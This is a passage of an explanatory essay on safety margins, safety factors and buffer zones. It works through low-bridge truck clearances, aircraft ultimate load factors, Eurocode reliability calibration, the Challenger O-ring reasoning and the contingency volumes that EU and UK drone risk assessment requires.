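# Safety factors and buffer zones around uncertain safety boundaries

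## Boundaries, margins and vague norms

A safety margin is a distance that people keep from a limit they must not cross, because they do not know exactly where they stand or where the limit lies. Aircraft designers build wings to bear more than the largest load they expect. Drone operators leave an empty strip around the flight area, and roboticists add a term to the software that overrides dangerous commands so that it intervenes early. People also keep a margin from limits that no instrument can locate. Company lawyers advise against conduct that a court might well allow, and developers of language models train them to refuse some requests that are probably harmless.

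Engineers' methods for sizing a margin make assumptions about the limit, and it is not obvious that these assumptions hold when the limit is set by a word such as "careless" or "harmful". The example of a truck and a low bridge illustrates them.

### One idea in three units

A boundary is the line between acceptable and unacceptable states or acts. For a truck passing under a bridge with 4.00 m of clearance, the boundary is a roof height of 4.00 m. A margin is the distance deliberately kept from the boundary, measured in the same unit. A driver who turns back whenever the truck measures more than 3.93 m high keeps a margin of 7 cm.

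A safety factor expresses the same thing as a ratio. Many engineering textbooks, as Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), in *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, explain for NASA, divide the highest load a part can carry by the largest load anyone expects to put on it, and then subtract one to get what they call the margin of safety. For the truck the ratio is 4.00 / 3.93, or about 1.018. Subtract one, multiply by 3.93 m, and the 7 cm comes back. (Aerospace engineers define both terms a little differently, by way of a separate design load.)

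A buffer zone is a margin made up of space that the system should not normally enter. Here it is the air between 3.93 m and 4.00 m above the road.

So the three terms describe the same gap, and the choice among them matters mostly when conditions change. A fixed length suits a tape measure whose error is the same few centimetres on a van and a tall truck, while a ratio suits an instrument whose error grows with the reading. Police radar has this kind of error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) gives an example in which the uncertainty is 2% of the speed. It is a guide from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, on deciding whether a measured item meets a limit. A ratio also needs a scale with a true zero, which height and speed both have.

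One can also divide the margin by the typical size of the error, and structural engineers base their reliability index on such a ratio.

### What the driver does not know

The driver may not know exactly how high the truck's roof is, because the ground is uneven, the tyres are softer than usual and the tape sags. Suppose the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so that about two readings in three fall within 3 cm of the true height. This assumption is an error model, which describes how far the true state or boundary may lie from the estimate, either as a bound or as a probability distribution.

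The driver may also not know a bridge's actual clearance, because it can change. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Vertical Clearance* tells engineers to post three inches (7.6 cm) less than they measure, a "clearance buffer" that leaves room for later layers of road surface. In New Jersey, NJDOT's *Clarifications to Vertical Underclearance Posting Requirements* calls the same three inches a "factor of safety", which allows for packed snow, which lowers the clearance, and bouncing suspension, which raises the truck. In Britain, Network Rail's *Prevention of Strikes on Bridges over Highways* uses a "safety margin" of 3 inches or 0.1 m for bounce. The federal manual on American road signs, FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), includes a reduction of up to three inches for places where frost moves the road. All of these are lengths, so they are margins in the sense above, whatever the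 agencies call them. The Texas and federal margins allow for movement of the boundary, the British one for movement of the truck, and New Jersey's for both.

The agencies also maintain these margins. Texas crews remeasure the clearance after any work that could change it, and replace the sign if less than two inches of buffer remains. Network Rail treats a margin that has shrunk below three inches as urgent. It also wants the sign changed when the margin has grown to six inches, to keep signs consistent across the country, though it concedes that the larger margin is not unsafe.

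When both the truck and the bridge are uncertain, the errors combine, and they combine by less than simple addition. If the truck's height has a standard deviation of 3 cm and the surveyed clearance has one of 4 cm, and the two errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 cm. A single margin that holds the risk to 1% is then about 12 cm. A highway engineer and a driver who each covered their own error to 1%, without talking to each other, would together keep about 16 cm. (Independence is doing real work here. A new layer of asphalt only ever lowers the clearance, and it needs its full thickness.)

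Unlike at the bridge, the boundary may have no exact place at all. Suppose a household has the rule "don't phone people late in the evening". Anyone who understands the rule would agree that a call at three in the morning breaks it and a call at noon does not, so these are clear cases. A call at 9:40 p.m. is a borderline case, which the rule leaves unsettled. A rule whose key term has borderline cases is a vague norm. The household could decide that "late" means after 9:30, or after 10:00. Either decision is an admissible sharpening, which makes the term exact by settling every borderline case without changing the clear ones. "After noon" is not an admissible sharpening, because it would forbid calls that were clearly fine.

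A better tape measure would give the driver a more accurate height for the truck, and a new survey would do the same for the bridge's clearance. A better clock would not help with the 9:40 call, because the caller already knows the exact time and neither the caller nor anyone else in the house knows whether that counts as late.

Philosophers disagree about borderline cases. The standard example is "bald". Vecsey (2012), in *On the Epistemic Status of Borderline Cases*, sets out and disputes Timothy Williamson's view that an exact number of hairs divides the bald from the rest, though nobody could find out what it is. On Williamson's view, the 9:40 call also falls on a definite side of a line, like a load on a bridge whose strength no one can measure.

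Engineering methods implicitly assume an answer to this. OIML limits its procedures to items with a single measurable property that has "an essentially unique true value", and to cases where someone has already stated the limit. It calls choosing the limit a business or policy decision. That leaves only measurement error for the procedures to handle.

### What a centimetre of margin is worth

Suppose the bridge's clearance is exactly 4.00 m and the tape's error has a standard deviation of 3 cm. If the driver goes under whenever the tape shows 4.00 m or less, a truck that measures exactly 4.00 m has an even chance of hitting the bridge. A 7 cm margin lowers the cut-off to 3.93 m. A truck that measures 3.93 m hits the bridge only if the tape read at least 7 cm low, which is 2.33 standard deviations and has a chance of about 1%. This is the highest risk among the trucks that go through, and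 one that measures 3.85 m has practically none.

Metrologists call this type of margin a guard band and often set it at two standard deviations. According to OIML, this keeps the chance of accepting a bad item to at most 2.3%. At the bridge, the guard band would be 6 cm.

The drawback of a margin is that people give up some acceptable states or acts by staying back from the boundary. Here, some trucks that would have fitted are turned away. The driver of a truck that measures 3.95 m turns back, although the truck has a 95% chance of clearing the bridge. A truck whose true height is 3.90 m has 10 cm to spare, but about one time in six it will measure more than 3.93 m and have to take a detour.

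No cut-off eliminates both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. OIML gives the example of a factory that makes precision resistors, of which 90 in every 100 meet the specification. The factory sets its test limits slightly inside the specified ones. The test catches 9 of the 10 bad resistors but also rejects 7 of the 90 good ones, so nearly half of the rejected resistors meet the specification. Tighter test limits would catch more bad resistors but also reject more good ones. The only way to reduce both errors together is to measure better or to make better resistors.

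How far back to stay therefore depends on what each error costs. Let each centimetre of margin cost c, in detours and lost loads, and let a strike cost L. Write f for the error density, the curve whose area between two points is the probability that the error falls between them. For a truck at the cut-off, a margin of m costs

c·m + L·P(error > m).

Now widen the margin by a sliver. The extra cost is c per centimetre. The saving is the loss L times the probability that the error lies in that sliver, which is f(m) per centimetre. While the saving is larger, it pays to widen further, and the total is lowest where the two are equal:

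L·f(m) = c.

With c = 1 and L = 1000, and the 3 cm normal curve for f, the solution is about 9.4 cm.

| Margin | Chance of a strike | Cost of the margin | Expected loss from strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 cm | 4.8% | 5 | 47.8 | 52.8 |
| 7 cm | 1.0% | 7 | 9.8 | 16.8 |
| 9.4 cm | 0.09% | 9.4 | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| 12 cm | 0.003% | 12 | 0.03 | 12.0 |

The familiar 1% risk of a strike is too high for the weights used here. A driver who keeps 7 cm is acting as if a strike were only about 114 times as bad as an extra centimetre of margin. In the table, a margin 2.4 cm too small is also worse than one 2.6 cm too large.

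The best margin depends far more on the error than on the stakes. Doubling L to 2000 adds about 0.6 cm to it, whereas doubling the standard deviation to 6 cm raises it from 9.4 cm to about 17 cm. People tend to argue about L, so it helps that a factor of two either way hardly matters. A mistake in the error model is much more serious. If the errors have the same standard deviation but large ones are more common than the normal curve allows, as under the Laplace distribution, the 9.4 cm margin leaves a strike risk of about 0.6%, seven times what the driver believes.

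Network Rail counted 1,706 strikes on British railway bridges in the year to March 2026, at a cost of about £13.25m, according to Nation.Cymru's *Vehicles hit railway bridges 72 times across Wales and the borders*. That puts L at about £7,800 a strike, which would make c nearly £8 a centimetre in the worked example. A trade report, Business Motoring's *Fleet operators warned as bridge strikes peak in October*, gives a higher average of about £13,000. The margin depends so little on L that using the higher figure changes it by only half a centimetre or so.

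Who pays matters more. The railway bears much of the cost of a strike, in delays and repairs, while the haulier bears the whole cost of a detour. A haulier who expected to pay only a tenth of L would correctly calculate that its best margin was about 6.8 cm, with a strike risk of 1.1%.

Business Motoring also reports Network Rail research in which 43% of lorry drivers admitted that they had not measured their vehicle before setting off. The 3 cm curve does not apply to these drivers, and a margin of 7 cm or 9.4 cm from a height they have not checked offers very little protection. My own error would be centimetres with a tape and half a metre without one, and theirs would presumably be similar.

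A margin can also be placed beyond the boundary. Before writing a ticket, a police officer with a radar wants to be sure that the driver really was speeding. With a limit of 100 km/h and the 2% uncertainty mentioned above, OIML calculates that the officer should wait for a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% certain. This margin protects the driver, because the officer's main concern is to avoid punishing an innocent person. A motorist who fears a ticket stays below 100 km/h to be sure of not speeding. This leaves a band of speeds around the limit at which a careful motorist won't drive and a careful officer won't write a ticket.

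### A sign without a number

If the sign at the bridge said "loads of reasonable height" instead of giving a number, and an officer enforced it, some loads would clearly be reasonable, some clearly would not, and many would fall in between. Even if drivers knew their load's height to the millimetre, some would still want to stay on the safe side. What would they put into the formula?

The cost c of a margin counts only the acceptable loads left behind, and for a borderline load nobody can say whether it was acceptable. L is harder to determine. A strike visibly dents the bridge, but an unreasonably high load may leave no trace except an officer's ruling. It is then unclear whether L is the fine or the harm the sign's wording was meant to prevent, which might be slight for a load a little too high and grave for one far too high.

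The quantity f measured how far the truth might lie from an estimate, which requires a point to measure from. Several things could stand in for f: the spread of rulings that different officers would give on the same load, the spread of admissible sharpenings of "reasonable", or, if Williamson is right, the driver's doubt about a line that exists but that nobody can find. Each would give a margin, though probably a different one, and it is not clear that any of them is the f in the formula.

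## Safety factors in aircraft and buildings

The designer of an aircraft wing doesn't know exactly how much load gusts and pilots will put on it, or how much it can bear before it breaks. The wing's strength depends on the metal, the drawings and the workmanship. Since the 1930s, American aircraft designers have allowed for this uncertainty with a single safety factor of 1.5. Building engineers once used a single factor too, but they now use several smaller ones tied to a probability of collapse.

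### Limit load and ultimate load

Designers begin with the limit load, the largest load they expect the structure to meet in service. They multiply it by the safety factor to get the ultimate load, which the structure must carry without breaking. For large airliners in the United States, federal aviation rules (14 CFR 25.303) require a factor of 1.5 on the prescribed limit loads, unless another rule specifies otherwise. Under Section 25.305, the structure may not deform permanently in any harmful way at limit load, but it may do so at ultimate load as long as it holds for at least three seconds.

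Suppose a wing has a limit load of 100 tonnes, and therefore an ultimate load of 150 tonnes, but can carry 165 tonnes. Under the definitions that Raju and colleagues give, aerospace engineers would report a safety factor of 1.5 and a "margin of safety" of 0.10, because they count only the strength beyond 150 tonnes as margin. Under the textbook definitions, the same wing has a safety factor of 1.65 and a margin of safety of 0.65. In aerospace, a margin of safety of zero means that the part meets the 1.5 factor exactly.

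A safety factor also means little unless one knows which load it multiplies. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, compared national rules for a NATO research group. Britain required a factor of 2.0 until 1936, Germany moved between 2.0 and 1.8, and the American rules of 1934 had 1.5. Yet for very heavy aircraft, the American rules required a stronger wing than the last German rules because they assumed a higher load. The German rules assumed that pulling out of a dive would load the wings with twice the aircraft's weight, and the American rules assumed two and a half times. The ultimate load was therefore 1.8 × 2.0 = 3.6 times the weight under the German rules and 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times under the American ones.

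### Where the 1.5 came from

Raju and colleagues repeat a popular account that derives the 1.5 safety factor from the properties of aluminium. By 1932, they write, there was evidence that the parts of successful aeroplanes did not bend permanently in service. The usual alloy, 17ST, broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to bend permanently. A part just strong enough to avoid permanent bending at limit load would therefore break at 1.5 times that load, without any added strength.

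The NASA structural engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen reject this in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. The US Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for the loads on aircraft tails when it began to use 24ST, an alloy whose ratio does lie close to 1.5. They also give ratios from a 1940 handbook: 1.72 for plain 17ST sheet, 1.85 for clad 17ST sheet, less than 1.3 for the common aircraft steel X-4130, and 1.25 for spruce in compression. In their 2014 slides, *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, Modlin and Zipay list the aluminium story among the misconceptions about the factor and write that the NASA paper by Raju's group contains errors about the factor's history.

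A 1940 handbook is not conclusive evidence of what engineers believed in 1930. Ebner gives the story a little support. He reports that until about the end of the 1920s, aircraft materials began to yield at 0.6 to 0.7 of their breaking stress, which puts the ratio of breaking to yield stress between 1.4 and 1.7. But his German evidence counts against the story. A German draft rule of 1927 also took this ratio to be 1.5, but it added a factor of 1.4 against permanent bending, so parts in tension needed a factor of 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 against breaking. German and American engineers therefore started from the same ratio and arrived at different factors. The ratio gives a factor of 1.5 only if engineers have already decided to let the limit load reach the point of permanent bending.

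Sources give different safety factors for aircraft of the 1920s. In flight tests early in the decade, American pilots measured accelerations of around 8 g while pulling a fighter out of dives. Designers then had to allow for up to 12 g, which Ebner reckons as a factor of about 1.5. Zipay and colleagues put the nominal factor of the 1920s at 2.0. The Air Corps applied 1.5 to tails in 1930 and made it a general design requirement in March 1934. Modlin and Zipay write that nobody could justify the figure statistically at the time, but engineers could see that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely. So the factor did have an error model of a sort, which covered whatever had happened to those aircraft in those years with those pilots.

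### What the 1.5 covers

Engineers who use the factor disagree about what it covers. Zipay and colleagues say it covers loads above the limit load, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the stress calculation assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the stress analysis, poor design, or scatter in the strength of the metal, which engineers already allow for by using statistically low values. They also exclude what they call process escapes, such as misdrilled holes or the wrong fasteners, and consider it luck if the factor saves a structure with a misdrilled hole.

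Raju and colleagues, at the same agency, write nearly the opposite. They say the factor covers variations in material properties and the limits of analysis methods, but not uncertainty about external loads. Ebner, half a century earlier, included all three.

The disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose a stress analyst relies on the 1.5 safety factor to cover actual stresses 10% higher than calculated, while a pilot relies on it when flying into a gust that loads the wing to 140% of the limit. Either alone is within the factor of 1.5, but together they give 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54, and a wing with no strength beyond the required 1.5 breaks. The analyst and the pilot have unknowingly used the same margin. This duplication is dangerous, unlike that at the bridge, where the highway engineer and the driver each kept a separate margin.

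Engineers also apply safety factors in cases that the original reasoning did not cover. Another misconception that Modlin and Zipay list is that a spacecraft part with a factor of 2.0 needs no strength test. They trace it to the early Space Shuttle programme, when some Air Force payloads needed modifications after passing tests at ultimate load, and engineers agreed to accept the modifications on a calculated factor of 2.0. Payload designers came to use the figure as an informal rule for parts that had never been tested. A high factor does not help if the designer has misunderstood which parts carry the load, or if the material is brittle.

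NASA's safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft has a similar history. Air Force engineers proposed it for the large boosters of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned spaceplane, together with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. Zipay and colleagues stress that the two belonged together. NASA kept the 1.4 in its programmes but accepted a yield factor of 1.0, which leaves no reserve against permanent bending beyond limit load. It made up for the lower factor partly by controlling the loads. Engineers updated the ascent software on launch day to suit the wind, restricted how crews could fly the re-entry, and checked their structural models with instruments in flight. In the 1990s a working group from all the NASA centres set 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures. Its members wanted the same figure for crewed and robotic craft because a lower one would save too little weight to justify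 the added risk.

### What extra strength weighs

This margin adds weight, which an aircraft carries on every flight. Zipay and colleagues use a rule from a study of aluminium aeroplanes built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight grows with the safety factor raised to the power 0.604. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 multiplies the weight by (1.4/1.5)^0.604, or about 0.96, a saving of 4%. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.25 saves about 10%, and raising it from 1.5 to the old factor of 2.0 would add 19%. Modlin and Zipay say it is another misconception that a lower factor saves a lot of weight, and they prefer other ways to save it, such as tighter manufacturing tolerances and a review of the assumed loads. Removing weight from a finished design cost about $10,000 a pound on the Apollo lunar module and $50,000 on the Shuttle.

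Zipay and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to show how the lower factor affects safety. Loads follow a normal distribution, the limit load lies a certain number of standard deviations from the mean, and the structure breaks exactly at ultimate load. If the limit load lies at three standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5, and the chance of exceeding it is about 3 in a million. A factor of 1.4 puts the breaking point at 4.2, and the chance rises to about 13 in a million. Saving the first 4% of weight therefore makes a small probability about four times larger. The position of the limit load matters far more. If it lies at only two standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 3.0, and the chance of exceeding it is 1.3 in a thousand, some 400 times higher than with the limit load at three.

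In February 2006, Airbus loaded the wings of a full-size A380 test airframe on the ground in Toulouse, and one broke at about 1.45 times limit load, 3% short of the required 1.5. Airbus stiffened the wing on production aircraft, which reportedly added about 30 kg. Under the weight formula, the increase would have been 2% of a structure weighing many tonnes. The formula applies when every part of the wing is made stronger, but Airbus needed to add metal only in the one place the test had shown to be too weak.

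Aircraft do meet loads beyond the limit, though very rarely. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in turbulence that investigators judged to be considerably beyond the design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and the people on board felt up to 5 g, yet the crew recovered. Zipay and colleagues cite such survivals to show what the 1.5 factor is for. The factor can hardly be the whole explanation for the 747, because the American rules that Ebner quotes imply only 3.75 g at ultimate load for a fully loaded aircraft of that class. Part of the explanation is likely that the aircraft was near the end of a long flight and had burned most of its fuel, and a lighter aircraft puts less load on its wings at the same g.

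### Three designs with a factor of 2

Structural engineers turned the relation between factor and probability into a method. Suppose that the strength of a beam and the load on it both vary, independently, and both follow normal distributions. The beam fails when the load exceeds the strength, that is, when the gap between them falls below zero. The average gap is the mean strength minus the mean load. Its standard deviation is the square root of the summed variances, by the same rule that combined the errors in the truck and the bridge. Dividing one by the other gives the reliability index:

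β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load).

The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between zero and the average gap between strength and load. Engineers use the normal curve to convert it into a probability of failure. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, instead defines β from the probability of failure, so engineers can also use it when the distributions are not normal. The two definitions agree for independent normal variables.

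If three designs each have a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100, in any unit, all three have a safety factor of 2 and an average gap of 100 between strength and load.

| Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | β | Chance of failure | Factor needed for β = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 | below 1 in a trillion | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.5 | about 2 in 10,000 | 2.1 |
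| 40 | 30 | 2.0 | about 2% | 4.9 |

The last column gives the factor that would bring each design to a β of 3.8, a target that the European building codes use. It assumes that the scatter in strength stays the same percentage of the mean, as it would if the engineer simply used more of the same material. The factor in the bottom row is as high as 4.9 because adding strength this way also adds scatter, which offsets much of the gain. If the builder found a supplier whose material varied half as much, the factor needed would fall from 4.9 to about 2.5.

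The figure in the top row is somewhat doubtful because it depends entirely on the shape of the normal curve seven standard deviations from the mean, and nobody has tested a trillion beams to check it.

### Partial factors

Few practising engineers calculate β. They follow codes such as the Eurocodes, the European structural design standards, which already include the results of that calculation in a few numbers. Engineers start with a deliberately pessimistic figure for each quantity, called its characteristic value. For a material, this is usually the strength that 95% of samples exceed, 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. For wind, it is the pressure with a 2% chance of being exceeded in a given year. They then multiply each load by its own partial factor, divide each strength by another, and check that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load.

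The middle design in the table illustrates Vrouwenvelder's simple method for finding partial factors. Its strength and load have equal standard deviations, so each contributes half the variance and gets a weight of √0.5, or 0.71. With a target β of 3.8, the strength used in the check lies 0.71 × 3.8 = 2.7 standard deviations below its mean, at 146. The load lies equally far above its mean, at 154. The characteristic strength, 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, is 167. Dividing 167 by 146 gives a partial factor of 1.14 for the material. With the mean as the characteristic load, the partial factor for the load is 1.54. An engineer who applies these factors gets a strength of 146 and a load of 154, and must reject the design. This is the right result, since the design's β is only 3.5. Raising the mean strength to about 210 makes the two values equal, in agreement with the 2.1 in the table.

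Vrouwenvelder confirms that the basic Eurocode sets a target β of 3.8 for a working life of 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 (he rounds it to 8). The target rises to 4.3 where failure would have serious consequences and falls to 3.3 where they would be minor. He notes that the target ignores the cost of making a particular structure safer, although it should depend on this under the theory used to balance detours against strikes at the low bridge. The Eurocode does not state whether its target comes from such an economic balance or from a limit on the danger to people, and he calls the matter unsolved among code writers.

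In practice the target has usually come from existing buildings. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, describes how code writers calibrate. They compute β for a set of typical structures designed to the current code and take the average as the target. Then they adjust the partial factors until new designs come as close to that average as possible. This reduces the differences in safety between structures but keeps the overall level that earlier engineers had arrived at by judgement, much as the Air Corps took 1.5 from aircraft that were already flying. Teichgräber also describes how British engineers arrived at one of those earlier levels. The safety factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early 20th century. In 1939, because steel was scarce, the standards body cut it to 1.6 for members in bending and 1.8 for members in tension. After the war engineers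 considered the lower factors reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

One set of safety factors has to serve many structures, so it meets the target level of safety only on average. Engineers also check a building beam by beam. A frame that can still carry its load after losing a beam is safer than these checks suggest, while a structure that collapses when any one member fails is less safe than they suggest.

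### Hidden safety

Codes also contain a margin that is not part of the safety factors. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a project page from the Technical University of Munich, explains that code writers keep their models simple and tend to simplify on the safe side. Replacing the simple model with an accurate one removes the extra strength that the simplification added, which makes the structure less safe, but it also makes the engineer's predictions more precise, which makes the structure safer. It is not obvious in advance which effect is stronger.

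Teichgräber compared the Eurocode's wind model with an engineer's best model, based on long-term wind measurements at the site and wind-tunnel tests on a scale model, across a range of typical materials and loads. When he used the better models and left the partial factors unchanged, the required strength fell by 38% on average, and the probability of failure rose to 4.2 times its former value. An extra factor of 1.20 on the wind load restored the original average safety, but the required strength was still 30% lower than under the standard model.

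So most of the apparent surplus was unnecessary, but a smaller part had been helping to hold buildings up, though no one had counted on it. The 30% figure overstates the wasted material, though. Teichgräber notes that making a beam 30% weaker in bending saves less than 30% of its material, and that limits on sagging or swaying, which he left out, often determine a beam's size. Some builders have no wind tunnel and must accept the surplus to use a rule that works without one.

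The numbers depend on assumptions about how far off each model is. He had good evidence for wind pressure, from 265 German weather stations where measured values averaged 0.82 of those in the code. He took the figures for the exposure coefficient, which allows for terrain and building height, from an earlier author and found no data to check them. Improving this component alone tripled the probability of failure, more than improving any other single component did, so the 4.2 depends heavily on the least certain input. He warns that the calibration is sensitive to such assumptions.

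His second case concerns concrete road bridges. A bridge designed directly from a traffic simulation would be about six times as likely to fail as one built to the code. Using the simulation to reassess existing bridges gave a more encouraging result. Teichgräber imagined a 30% rise in traffic loads and passed a bridge only if the simulation required no more strength than the code had originally given it. About 69% passed, and their average probability of failure was lower than that of all the bridges under the original traffic. The bridges that passed kept any surplus strength they had been built with, whereas designing a new bridge from the simulation would remove that surplus.

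### Dangers without a probability

The table of three designs is the reliability engineers' main argument. An engineer who applies a factor of 2 to everything will build some beams that practically never fail and others that fail one time in fifty, and can't tell which is which from the factor alone. Calibration at least puts the material where it is needed.

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) accept that probabilistic methods are useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. But they argue that in most applications the uncertainties are too great for anyone to calculate an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability, so they think engineers need both methods.

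The two sides would disagree about the top row of the table. A reliability engineer who trusts the standard deviations of 10 and 10 would cut the factor from 2 to about 1.5, which reduces the required strength by a quarter. An engineer who agrees with Doorn and Hansson would ask whether those standard deviations cover everything that can happen to the beam. They include the scatter in tested samples and recorded loads, but not unforeseen uses of the building or unstudied kinds of decay, and some of the strength removed may have been the only protection against these.

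Vrouwenvelder agrees that failure probabilities in reliability engineering are not observable frequencies. He treats them as degrees of belief, which an engineer can revise after an inspection. This lets the calculation include gaps in knowledge as well as random variation. But engineers cannot hold a belief about a danger they have not thought of. For hazards that they have forgotten, underestimated or never known, he turns to robustness, which means arranging a structure so that damage in one place does not spread to the whole.

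Extra strength protects against an unforeseen danger only if the danger adds load or removes strength, and does so by less than the factor. Metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, is an example of a danger that a factor may not cover. Ebner describes tests in which the fatigue strength of aluminium parts stayed the same while manufacturers made the alloys stronger. Designers who used the new alloys with the old factor of 1.5 could raise the working stress in proportion to the new strength, and the parts then wore out sooner. One high-strength alloy needed a factor of 2.3 to reach the required service life. Before engineers understood this, they could not have seen the problem from the factor of 1.5, because it measured the margin against a different kind of failure.

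In Ebner's time, American designers responded to fatigue by assuming that any single main member might crack through and requiring the rest of the structure to still carry substantial loads without it. This approach is now called robustness. It requires no estimate of the crack's probability and does not depend on the crack's cause, but the designer must have considered the loss of a member.

Some engineers who kept a factor against fatigue made it depend on how much they knew. The American proposals of 1957 that Ebner reports divided the average life of the test pieces by 6 if a manufacturer had tested one piece, by 4.5 if it had tested three and by 3.5 if it had tested six. The factor of 1.5 on static loads does not depend on the amount of evidence, so an entirely new type of aircraft gets the same factor as one whose predecessors have flown for decades.

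### Gross error

Human error is probably the largest omission from the calculated probabilities. Vrouwenvelder lists mistakes in design, materials and construction, as well as misuse, poor maintenance and miscommunication. Methods for estimating such errors exist, but he thinks engineers are still far from combining them usefully with structural calculations. Engineers leave errors to quality assurance, which he describes as separate from reliability analysis.

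A rough calculation suggests why a larger factor is a poor substitute for checking. The middle design in the table, strengthened to a mean of 210 to meet the target, has a calculated failure probability of 7 in 100,000. If a mistake halves the strength of one building in a thousand, each of those buildings has about a 41% chance of failing, which adds 41 failures per 100,000 buildings to the calculated 7. Making every building 10% stronger cuts the calculated 7 to about 1, but it only cuts the failures due to mistakes from 41 to 25, for a total of 26. An independent check that catches half the mistakes brings the total down to about 28 without adding any material.

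The gross error rate of one in a thousand is only an assumption, and real rates are hard to find. At one in 100,000, the errors would hardly matter, but an engineer who wants to rely on the 7 has to believe the rate is very low.

A safety factor sometimes absorbs an error, and engineers may then accept the flawed part. After the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators examined the steel rings that attached the Shuttle's boosters to its fuel tank. Tests on a scrapped ring showed that the material was weaker than the design required. The accident board asked NASA to restore the factor of 1.4 and replace the deficient material, which meant that two existing rings could not be used as they were. Raju and colleagues wrote their paper in response to a related request that NASA audit its safety factors. Most of the hardware in the four projects they examined met 1.4, and managers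 had granted exceptions for the rest. They recommended that a waiver for reusable hardware count as a single exception, not a precedent, because a successful flight makes the next waiver easier to grant.

### A safety factor of three

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the Space Shuttle's boosters, and on several flights hot gas eroded them. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius. NASA officials divided the second depth by the first and were reassured by what they called "a safety factor of three". In January 1986 a booster joint failed on the Challenger and seven people died.

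Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticized this arithmetic in an appendix to its report. He compared the O-rings to a bridge designed to carry three times the expected load without any beam cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings' designers had not meant them to erode. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," he wrote, and nobody could infer safety from it.

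In aircraft terms, the O-ring had already failed at limit load, the load a part is supposed to withstand without lasting damage. The designers had set the boundary at no erosion, and the eroded ring was past it. The ratio of three that officials quoted measured only how far the ring still was from breaking apart.

Officials also had no sound error model for the erosion. Engineers had fitted a curve to predict its depth, but Feynman pointed out that some measurements were twice the predicted value and others were half. This scatter alone could use up much of a safety factor of three, even without considering a launch in colder weather than before. A factor of three might have been reasonable if the designers had intended the rings to burn a little on each flight and had known why the depth varied and by how much.

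## Buffer zones around drone flights

A structural engineer has to allow for uncertainty about both the load and the strength. A drone operator has a simpler boundary, a line on a map with exact coordinates that doesn't move between flights. The operator's uncertainty is about the drone, because its satellite receiver may be off by a few metres and it needs time and room to stop if it crosses the line at speed.

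In the European Union, drone flights too risky for the general rules but not risky enough to require full aircraft certification fall into a "specific" category, and their operators need an authorisation. One accepted way to apply is to use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) brought version 2.5 into EU practice with its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

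Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adapted version 2.5 as UK SORA. It adopted the method on 3 March 2025 (CAA notice, 2025) and put it into effect on 23 April (CAA, *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM*, 2025). An amended text is due to apply from 1 October 2026, according to an editorial note in the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*. Switzerland also applies the EU regulation, but *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), from its civil aviation office, FOCA, still used version 2.0 in July 2025.

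### Zones within zones

In normal operation, the drone stays in the innermost zone, the flight geography (the CAA calls it the flight volume). The contingency volume surrounds it. A drone that enters the contingency volume has not yet endangered anyone, but EASA always counts the entry as abnormal, and the crew must bring the drone back or land it safely. Together, the two zones make up the operational volume. Its outer edge is the boundary, and a drone that has crossed it counts as out of control.

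The ground risk buffer surrounds the operational volume on the ground and is where a drone that has left the volume should come down. The adjacent ground area lies beyond the buffer and is where a drone might crash if it flew away and nobody could stop it. This area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, but EASA sets a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km.

The contingency volume is a buffer zone for a drone that has strayed but still responds to commands, while the ground risk buffer is for a drone whose flight has to end. The inner and outer edges of the contingency volume are rather like the limit load and ultimate load of a wing, since a drone may cross the inner edge as long as it stops before the outer one.

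### The contingency distance, term by term

How wide should the contingency volume be? EASA adds up five distances:

d = positioning error + position-keeping error + map error + v·t + v² / (2·g·tan θ)

Here v is the drone's highest speed during the operation, t is the reaction time, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and θ is the angle at which the drone leans back to brake. The German aviation authority evidently uses the same formula, since it appears in Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a commercial tool that follows the authority's guide.

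EASA suggests 3 m for the positioning error, which is the distance between the satellite receiver's reading and the drone's true position. The position-keeping error, also 3 m, is how far the drone may wander from the spot or path its autopilot is set to hold. The map error of 1 m allows for a line on the map that does not quite match the ground. These three bounds form an error model.

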